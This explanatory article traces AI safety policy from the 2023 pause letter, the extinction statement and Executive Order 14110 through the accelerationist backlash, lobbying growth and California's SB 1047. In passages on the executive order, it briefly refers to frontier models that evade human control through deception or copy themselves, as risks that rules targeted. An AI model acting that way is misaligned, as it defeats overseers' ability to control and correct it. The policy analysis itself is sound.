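# The political backlash against AI safety policy and the government retreat of 2025

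## What altruists had gained by the end of 2023

AI safety policy is government policy on accidents, misuse and loss of control involving advanced artificial intelligence. It reached heads of government in 2023, when the United States and Britain took up the idea that the most capable AI systems might cause a catastrophe. Companies, investors and writers who wanted faster development then organised against safety policy. California's governor vetoed a major safety bill in 2024, President Donald Trump revoked the main US order on AI in January 2025, and governments turned their safety institutes and summits toward innovation and national security. Some government attention to AI risk returned in 2026. The people who paid for the influence won in 2023 have a practical interest in how much of it survived.

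Many of those people were altruists, meaning people, funders and organisations who work on AI risk for the good of present and future people in general. Many altruists have ties to effective altruism, a movement that compares causes to find where money or time can do the most good. Some also accept longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. For a longtermist, even a small chance that AI ends human civilisation is a very large expected loss, because it includes everyone who would have lived afterwards. People can worry about AI catastrophe without accepting that argument.

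The main funder was Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped the couple give more than $4 billion across all causes and began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. It picks causes that are important, tractable and neglected, favoring neglected ones because it expects a dollar to go further where few others give. Its money reached Washington partly through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), the foundation gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Two nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety,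 did the most to make the case for AI safety to the public.

Leverage and durability help in judging what this spending bought. Leverage is how much an extra unit of altruists' money, work or access changes what governments and companies do about AI. Durability is how long a political gain continues to have an effect after the people and conditions that produced it change. A donor deciding whether to spend now or save for a more influential moment needs to estimate both. If opponents have the same chance *p* of undoing a gain every year, it lasts 1/*p* years on average, which is two years if *p* is one half and twenty if *p* is one in twenty. If each year of effect is worth the same, the twenty-year gain needs only a tenth of the leverage to be worth as much as the two-year one. Money saved for *T* years at a return *r* grows by a factor of (1 + *r*)^*T*, so a dollar becomes about $1.63 after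 ten years at 5%. Saving is then the better choice if leverage times durability in ten years will be more than about 61% of what it is today.

The calculation leaves out when the effect occurs. A rule that lapses before dangerous systems exist protects nobody directly, though it may leave behind trained officials and working methods. A donor who saves money for later may miss the decisive period. Coefficient Giving writes of a "narrow window" for technical and policy safeguards, and Moskovitz and Tuna have committed to spending most of their wealth within their lifetimes.

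### From an open letter to a summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its more capable model GPT-4 the following March. Within days, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March that eventually gathered nearly 32,000 signatures. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. No leading laboratory paused. The letter's less famous requests included new regulators, liability for harm, watermarking of AI output, and government tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. Some of these requests appeared in federal policy seven months later.

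On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement made no policy demands, and its brevity let people who agreed on little else sign it. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the web forum LessWrong, the organisers said they hoped to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that people can raise in politics without losing their standing.

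In July, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These were public promises to the government that no law enforced. The companies promised to make sure their products were safe before release, and some of the promises called for third-party oversight, the Associated Press reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). The administration said in its fact sheet, reproduced in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, that it was also developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. President Joe Biden signed the order on 30 October, but Congress passed no law on the most capable models.

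Two days after the signing, Britain opened an international summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union endorsed the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which focused on frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The signatories acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models through misuse or loss of control. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies suited to each country, support a research network and meet again in 2024, but the declaration had no means of enforcing these commitments. The declaration also encouraged countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, so a government that later wanted to talk mainly about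 innovation could cite it in support.

The summit week also produced the first two safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee that the prime minister had announced the UK institute on 26 October, and she enclosed its plan (Donelan (2023), *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The institute opened on 2 November and put the existing Frontier AI Taskforce "on a permanent footing" (UK Government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* explained to the movement's readers that the institute had no regulatory powers and no role in making policy. The US Commerce Department announced its counterpart in the same week and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the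 federal laboratory for measurement and technical standards. Neither institute had its own statute.

### How Executive Order 14110 worked

An executive order is a US president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it without Congress. It cannot create new powers, so Biden's lawyers had to rely on existing ones. They based the order's main requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents authority over industry for national defence.

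Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. Models with safeguards still met the definition.

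A company covered by the rule had to tell the government about its training plans and how it protected them. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), how it secured them, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until NIST wrote guidance for these tests, companies had to hand over any results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

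Nobody can check before training whether a model will turn out to be dangerous, so the drafters used a compute threshold, which applies a rule to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. They set it at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if the machines in one data centre could together reach 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster exactly at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take between eleven and twelve days to reach 10²⁶ operations and about 17 minutes to reach the biological threshold. These figures were provisional, and the Commerce Department was to replace them with its own technical conditions and keep those up to date.

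Under emergency economic powers, the order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules for American cloud providers. Providers would have to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity, and to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities.

The rest of section 4 handed out work with deadlines:

- NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for safe development and red-teaming, and to start on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities.
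- The Energy Department had the same 270 days to plan tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats.
- Agencies overseeing critical infrastructure had 90 days to assess how AI might make it more vulnerable, and had to repeat the exercise every year.
- The Homeland Security Department had 180 days to build NIST's existing risk framework into its guidelines for infrastructure owners. Officials were then to take steps toward making suitable parts of those guidelines mandatory.

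Section 4.2 of the order required companies to report on their training runs but gave officials no power to block a run or hold back a release. The pause letter's signatories had wanted much more. In an April 2024 paper, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation, warned that a new president could overturn the order and recommended that Congress consider something more permanent. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*).

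### Fellows, advisers and drafts

Altruists had also gained people inside government. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised for Fortune in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the Senate majority leader's three lieutenants on AI legislation, each had such a fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was working on a plan to license AI developers, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. The practice was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay people who work in government.

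The fellowships ran through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find placements of one or two years (Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*). Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million to start. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest (Washington Examiner, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*). Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and leaves fellows' work to their hosts. A source close to the institute added that some fellows doubt the arguments about catastrophic risk and have written against them. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman quoted in a hostile article, said Horizon was a separate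 organisation and dismissed the idea that the foundation had a say in choosing or placing fellows (The New American, *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*).

Both sides may be right, because a funder does not have to instruct anyone if it pays for a supply of people who already take its subject seriously. The same applies to more senior officials. In 2021 and 2022, Jason Matheny, who founded CSET, held senior technology posts in the Biden White House, where he hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had complied with all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

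The most specific claim of influence concerns RAND, which Matheny went on to run. Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million for him to spend at his discretion, and he put it into policy training and research, according to *RAND Corporation* by Good Ventures, the couple's own foundation. Open Philanthropy then added $10.5 million. In October 2023, Matheny told a RAND meeting that its analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week". That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4 of the executive order.

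Senator Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated those findings in a letter to Matheny demanding documents. He added that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before the signing. Cruz was arguing that the order was a censorship scheme, which its text does not support. The overlap could mean that RAND persuaded the White House or that the official already knew what the White House was planning. RAND described a smaller role for itself. By Cruz's account, a spokesperson called the work initial recommendations for some provisions, and DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports that spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday described RAND's business as doing research and sharing it. Neither statement denies that RAND contributed to the order.

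### How much was ChatGPT's doing

The timing of the 2023 summit and presidential order owes more to ChatGPT than to altruists, who had funded AI safety work since 2015 without either result. The ministerial foreword to the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) opened with the release of ChatGPT, calling it "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The Center for AI Safety also cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. Governments would probably have responded in some way whatever altruists did.

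Much of the order's statement of principles concerns workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, but Section 4 is about models that deceive their overseers, copy themselves or help an amateur make a pathogen. Few voters had encountered these dangers in ChatGPT, and politicians alarmed by it could have spent the year on fraud, jobs and discrimination instead. AI safety researchers had worried about deception, self-copying and pathogens for years, and some of them, or their colleagues, were now in the rooms where officials were drafting.

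The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT was released. The news site Semafor later named Buchanan as one of the key architects of the policy. People from altruist-funded institutions could evidently get results without public alarm, at least on a measure that national security officials had their own reasons to want.

ChatGPT probably created the demand for a policy, and altruists supplied a good part of its content on frontier models because they had people and drafts ready when hardly anyone else did. Credit can't be divided exactly, since Hinton and Bengio formed their views independently of any foundation, and the companies that signed up in July had commercial reasons to shape the rules early. But if this is roughly right, altruists had high leverage in 2023 for a reason they did not control, and that leverage was likely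 to fall once other groups with money arrived with their own drafts.

What they held at the end of the year rested on very different legal foundations:

| Legal form | Gain by the end of 2023 | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | None on frontier models in the US or Britain | Only a legislature, had there been one |
| Order | Executive Order 14110 | Any later president, by signature |
| Agency | The UK and US safety institutes | The ministers or cabinet secretary in charge, by changing the budget, name or task |
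| Promise | The July commitments; the Bletchley declaration | Each company or government, by ceasing to honour it |
| Staff | Horizon fellows; advisers from CSET | The host office, the voters who replace its occupant, or a funder who stops paying |
| Idea | Catastrophic AI risk as a respectable subject for governments | Nobody by a single act; opponents over time, by persuasion or ridicule |

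## How organised opposition formed, 2023 to 2024

The opposition began with ridicule. In May 2022 the pseudonymous Twitter user Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, and several readers asked what it was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name parodied effective altruism, which was popular at the time. Its inventors "decided to troll them a bit", Jezos said in a conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). The joke also expressed accelerationism, the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible and that slowing it does more harm than good.

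Opposition to AI safety policy gained a wealthy backer in 2023. Marc Andreessen had co-founded the browser company Netscape and then Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in young technology companies. On 6 June, a week after the extinction statement, Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, called the alarm about AI a moral panic. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reported that he told a podcast he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. This was counter-mobilization, the organising of opponents in response to a movement's gains. In October, two weeks before Biden signed his order, Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He included "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the slogans of a sixty-year campaign against technology, and put Beff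 Jezos first in a list of patron saints.

By the following summer the firm had a political programme. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups, which they called "Little Tech". They promised to support or oppose politicians on that issue alone, regardless of party. Hetzner (2024) reported that less than two weeks later both men were backing Trump and warning that Biden's administrative state threatened to crush start-ups.

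### The case for speed

In the founding e/acc text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022), beff argued from physics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are all ways of doing so. The policy argument uses Fisher's fundamental theorem from population genetics. In its simplest form, if each type in a population has a fixed fitness *w* and multiplies at that rate, average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness: d*w̄*/d*t* = Var(*w*). On this view, regulation slows improvement by making companies and technologies more alike, and officials work from crude models of a chaotic system, using information that gets worse on its way up to them.

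Fisher's theorem describes what spreads, which need not be good for anyone. It also applies to a virus that evolves to infect more people. Selection also needs survivors. When one of a thousand start-ups fails, the others carry on, but altruists worry about failures that destroy the whole population and leave nothing to select from. Beff wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, a conclusion most people would reject. Andreessen took almost the opposite view, that AI is a tool which people own and control. Both could oppose regulation without agreeing on whether machines would replace humanity.

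Andreessen's moral argument is that AI could find cures and prevent car crashes, so delaying it kills people. He calls such deaths "a form of murder". The victims are hard to see because nobody can name the patients a missing drug would have saved. His precedent is nuclear power, where he thinks excessive caution held back the technology and did enormous harm. Citing the economist William Nordhaus, he adds that inventors keep only about 2% of the value they create, so the public bears nearly all of the loss from delay.

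An altruist can accept all of this and still favour some delay. Suppose each year of delay leads to ten million deaths, so a six-month delay leads to five million. About eight billion people are alive, so the delay would save more lives than it loses if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 1,600. Counting future generations would make the required reduction far smaller. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the risk is real and whether waiting would reduce it. The argument against delay is also a weak objection to what Washington did in 2023, because Biden's order required reports and did not delay any model.

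Andreessen objected that nobody had stated the risk as a testable hypothesis, and he asked how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He wrote that AI is code and has no more desire to kill than a toaster. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs replied in marginal notes that Andreessen had changed his description of AI to suit his purpose, since earlier in the essay he had called AI tutors "infinitely compassionate". A program does not need desires to be dangerous, any more than a chess program needs ambition to win. Andreessen himself conceded, as Fortune (2023) noted, that criminals could use AI, and this danger does not depend on machines having motives.

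His demand for tests was reasonable in 2023, when few existed. But the reporting rules in Biden's order and the two safety institutes were meant to produce the missing evidence, so an opponent who wanted proof before regulation had good reason to support them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a "deny and delay" strategy from earlier policy disputes, in which calls for more evidence put off regulation until long after people needed it. AI companies also fund or carry out much of the research that would supply the evidence.

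Accelerationists also defend open models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Microsoft's *AI for startups* (2024), a joint statement with Andreessen Horowitz, credited open-source models with reducing "power imbalances" between large institutions and "scrappy upstarts". A stronger version of the argument is that if AI will be as powerful as the altruists expect, it is dangerous to let a few licensed companies and governments control it. The main reply is that a company can withdraw a faulty online service but cannot recall a file from thousands of computers, and that users can train the safeguards out of their copies. Openness does the most good while models are too weak for one malicious user to cause mass harm, and the two sides disagree about when that stops being true.

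Andreessen closed his June essay with the contest between China and the West, and other opponents of regulation soon relied on the same point. In its strongest form, the argument is that if a country restrains its own companies, a less scrupulous rival will build dangerous AI first. How much this matters depends on how much a rule slows companies down, and handing over test results takes little time. If both countries reason this way, each has a motive to skip precautions because the other might. China had also endorsed the Bletchley declaration and in 2023 issued binding rules on generative AI. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the defence of open models, because a Chinese laboratory can download them as easily as an American start-up can.

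### The charge of regulatory capture

The argument with the widest appeal was that regulation would benefit large AI companies. Andreessen borrowed an economists' story about alcohol prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned for the ban and bootleggers grew rich from it. In his telling, the altruists who support AI regulation are the Baptists, and the heads of large AI companies are the bootleggers, who want rules that keep out competitors. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, citing the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks then grew larger.

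AI regulation could plausibly favour large companies. A $1 million compliance bill would take a tenth of a start-up's $10 million budget but be trivial for Microsoft, as Andreessen Horowitz's head of AI policy argued to Lawfare. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that regulators who know they lack expertise turn to the companies that have it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies might also capture a central regulator, which they could use to protect their own work from AI.

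But the capture argument applies best to licensing, where an official decides who may enter a market, and much less to a rule that exempts small developers. An ordinary start-up could not afford to reach Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The theory also has trouble explaining why Microsoft, which would benefit from barriers to entry, signed a joint statement with investors who presented themselves as defenders of Little Tech. A critic in Tech Policy Press thought the investors were protecting their own portfolio, including from regulators who pursue fraud.

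The best evidence on what companies wanted comes from *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. They counted a policy as regulatory capture if it resulted from industry influence and harmed the public interest, so a rule could qualify by being too weak or too strict. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with AI policy experts, including a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at American and European think tanks. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

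| Channel of influence | What companies do | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Choose which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby in meetings, at dinners and through trade associations | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research through grants, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about models, or publicise only good news | 9 |
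| Status | Benefit from the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence coverage through sponsorship and relationships | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money or favours to politicians | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay or disrupt the writing of standards | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Most of the experts worried that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it applied. One said that worrying about barriers to entry made no sense "when we’re talking about billion-dollar training runs". The experts gave several reasons why a company might still ask for regulation, such as caring about safety or wanting the law to match what it already does, so that rivals have to spend as much.

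The study also found that technology companies, like the altruists' fellowships, were paying for technically trained staff in Congress. A former staffer said that such expertise made offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. Another interviewee said that when Horowitz announced in 2023 that his firm would fund like-minded candidates and oppose hostile ones, many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

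These numbers measure how often experts mentioned a channel, which may differ from how well it works. The sample was small and not random, and Wei and colleagues asked only about harmful influence by companies, leaving out cases where industry advice improved a policy. They also did not study influence by philanthropists. Wei was a fellow at RAND, which had received altruist money. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, and the researchers warned against citing the study as evidence that they had.

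David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as Trump's White House adviser on AI, repeated the charge on 14 October 2025. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*), and said it was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the accusation a week later, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan (2025), *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

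Sacks's version went further than Andreessen's. Andreessen had accepted that the Baptists were sincere, at least those who weren't paid to raise concerns. Sacks treated the warnings as a business tactic, so he had no need to discuss whether they were true. Anthropic does gain if the law requires practices the company already follows. But a company's profit from a warning is weak evidence that the warning is false, and Sacks's allies among investors had at least as much money at stake.

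### Mistral and the European AI Act

Europe came closer than the United States to binding rules in 2023, and companies fought them there too. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, as a law about particular uses of AI such as hiring or policing. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of the general-purpose models on which such applications are built. That November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper asking the EU to regulate only uses and have model developers follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at the start.

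France wanted to protect its national favourite, Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring. Mistral's lobbying relied on Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had helped to found the company. O had criticised the technology industry while in office, but he now pressed for a provision that would exempt Mistral. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed brought up his case unprompted. Interviewees also described companies trying to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced.

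Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and most of the duties survived. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their models cross that threshold, which is a tenth of the one in Biden's order. The three governments got a code of practice, but as a way for companies to show that they comply with binding duties.

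Mistral and three of the EU's largest governments softened the law but did not remove its core duties. They acted after the Parliament had already voted for those duties, and its negotiators would not give them up. In Washington, no comparable bill was close to passing, so opponents only needed to prevent one.

### The growth of lobbying

Federal lobbying on AI was flat from 2020 to 2022 and then grew quickly. In *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. The table below shows their counts next to the total spending of the two best-known AI laboratories. The spending figures for 2023 and 2024 are the least reliable and come from PowerMap (2026), an unsigned website that cites Senate filings. Those for the first half of 2025 are the sum of two quarterly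 figures from Axios (2025), and those for 2026 come from the Financial Times, as reported in digi.no's Norwegian news item *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

| Year | Organisations lobbying on AI | Lobbyists | Share of all federal lobbyists | OpenAI, total spending | Anthropic, total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 304 | 1,332 | 11% | no figure | no figure |
| 2023 | 594 | 2,210 | 17% | $0.26m | $0.28m |
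| 2024 | 821 | 3,101 | 24% | $1.76m | $0.72m |
| 2025 | 1,024 | 3,570 | 26% | $1.18m (first half) | $1.27m (first half) |
| 2026 | no figure yet | no figure yet | no figure yet | $2.22m (first half) | $3.53m (first half) |

OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, counted 774 organisations lobbying on AI in 2025, in an analysis that Truthout republished as *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. Its count is lower than Public Citizen's, probably because Public Citizen included lobbying on data centres and vehicles. Both groups found a sharp increase in 2023.

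Older technology companies still spend much more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology firm (Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). That was only slightly more than the $5.8 million it spent in the same quarter a year earlier (Axios (2025), *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*). Spending by the newer companies is growing faster. Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, more than the $1.25 million spent by Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips (Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes a further jump in AI companies' spending in the third quarter, as both parties criticised the industry and more regulation looked likely. Six leading firms, including Alphabet and OpenAI, employed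 307 lobbyists at the start of the year, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026).

The disclosure forms don't show how much of this money was spent on AI. A company reports one total for the quarter and lists its topics without dividing the total among them. The official list of issue areas has no entry for AI, so filers mention it in a free-text box. Meta's lobbyists also work on privacy, online safety, taxes and trade, so the AI share of the $5.9 million could be small or large. According to OpenSecrets, health, finance, insurance and property firms that mentioned AI in 2025 reported $503 million in lobbying altogether, most of it presumably on older concerns such as Medicare payments. Keyword searches also miss some AI lobbying, because a filing that mentions only "energy infrastructure" may cover a meeting about data centres.

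Published totals for AI lobbying therefore depend on the counting method. Bloomberg Government analysts estimated that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including $37.2 million in the last quarter (Bloomberg Law, *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, 2026). For the first quarter of 2026 they reported more than $53 million, up 36% from a year earlier (Oprysko, *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, 2026). That growth rate implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which would leave only about $54 million of the 2025 total for the two middle quarters combined. The annual total and the 2026 figure probably measure different things, so combining them would exaggerate the growth.

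Safety groups spent much less on lobbying. OpenSecrets found that organisations working on AI risk, civil rights and democratic protections typically spent in the low six figures a year or less, while Microsoft spent $10.1 million in 2025. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights spent $1.8 million, but AI is one of its many subjects. Tanglis and O'Grady, who counted each lobbyist once per client, found that companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of AI lobbying in 2025, with universities, unions and all advocacy groups making up the rest.

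This comparison understates the altruists' funding. Their money went mostly to research and to training people for government, which lobbying forms do not cover, and the $97 million for CSET is many times what any AI laboratory has spent on lobbyists. Some corporate money also went to lobbying on safety. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that in mid-2026 Anthropic's lobbyists were working on export controls and AI safety standards, among other subjects. But after 2023 the altruists lost their position as one of the few organised groups with anything to say about advanced AI. By 2025 a congressional office could hear from a thousand organisations on the subject, most of them businesses with more immediate concerns than the risk of human extinction.

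### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI initially supported AI regulation but later moved toward its opponents. On 16 May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. He said smaller companies and open-source projects below that level should be exempt, and he denied wanting regulatory capture. Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement.

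OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024. In March 2025 it asked the White House to free AI developers from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That May its chief executive, Sam Altman, returned to the Senate to testify before Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee. Cruz asked what would happen if the United States required government approval for AI in advance, and Altman said it would be "disastrous".

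OpenAI's support for regulation was less firm than Altman's 2023 Senate testimony suggested. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had asked European officials in 2022 to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's high-risk category. Wei and colleagues wrote that many AI companies were much less supportive of regulation in private than in public.

Accelerationists say OpenAI wanted licences while it was far ahead and lost interest when licensing no longer suited it. Altman's own explanation in 2025 was competition with China. A third possibility is that OpenAI risked little by proposing licensing in May 2023. No licensing bill was close to passing, and asking for one made the company look responsible when senators were alarmed. By 2025 the White House and the Senate majority were hostile to such rules, and a company that wanted their help with data centres and state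 laws had little to gain from repeating the request. Altruists had seen the support of leading companies as an advantage in 2023, but OpenAI's support for licensing lasted less than two years.

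## The campaign over California's SB 1047 and its veto, 2024

OpenAI's turn against regulation became public during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced in February 2024. Many of the companies that build frontier models are based in California, so without a federal statute, a law there could work almost like a national one. Three outside groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they proposed it and campaigned for it: the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which wants to curb the power of large technology companies.

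The bill drew on what altruists had gained in 2023. Wiener took its compute thresholds from Biden's executive order. In their June analysis of the bill, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted the pause letter and the extinction statement as reasons to act.

### What the final text required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. The committee estimated that this was about ten times the computation used to train any model then in existence. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on new data, became responsible for the result if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency was to update the computation thresholds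 every year, but it could not change the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included casualties or damage on that scale caused by an AI system acting with little human oversight, if the same act would be a serious crime for a person. The bill covered other harms of similar gravity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

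Developers of covered models had these duties:

- Before training, they had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down, and publish a safety plan. The plan had to explain how they would test the model and when they would shut it down.
- Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
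- Every year from 2026, they had to hire an outside auditor, publish a redacted version of the audit and send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer.
- Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, they had to report it to the attorney general.
- They could not stop or punish employees who reported violations or dangerous models to the state.

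The bill would have required companies that rented out very large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut that customer off.

Only the attorney general and employees seeking protection from retaliation could sue under the bill. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, that meant about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. The attorney general could also seek damages, or a court order before anyone was harmed. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its safety plan with those of its rivals.

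A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the agency's regulations and guidance but would have no power to license models. The governor would appoint five members: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure. Legislative leaders would choose the other four.

### What Wiener gave up in August

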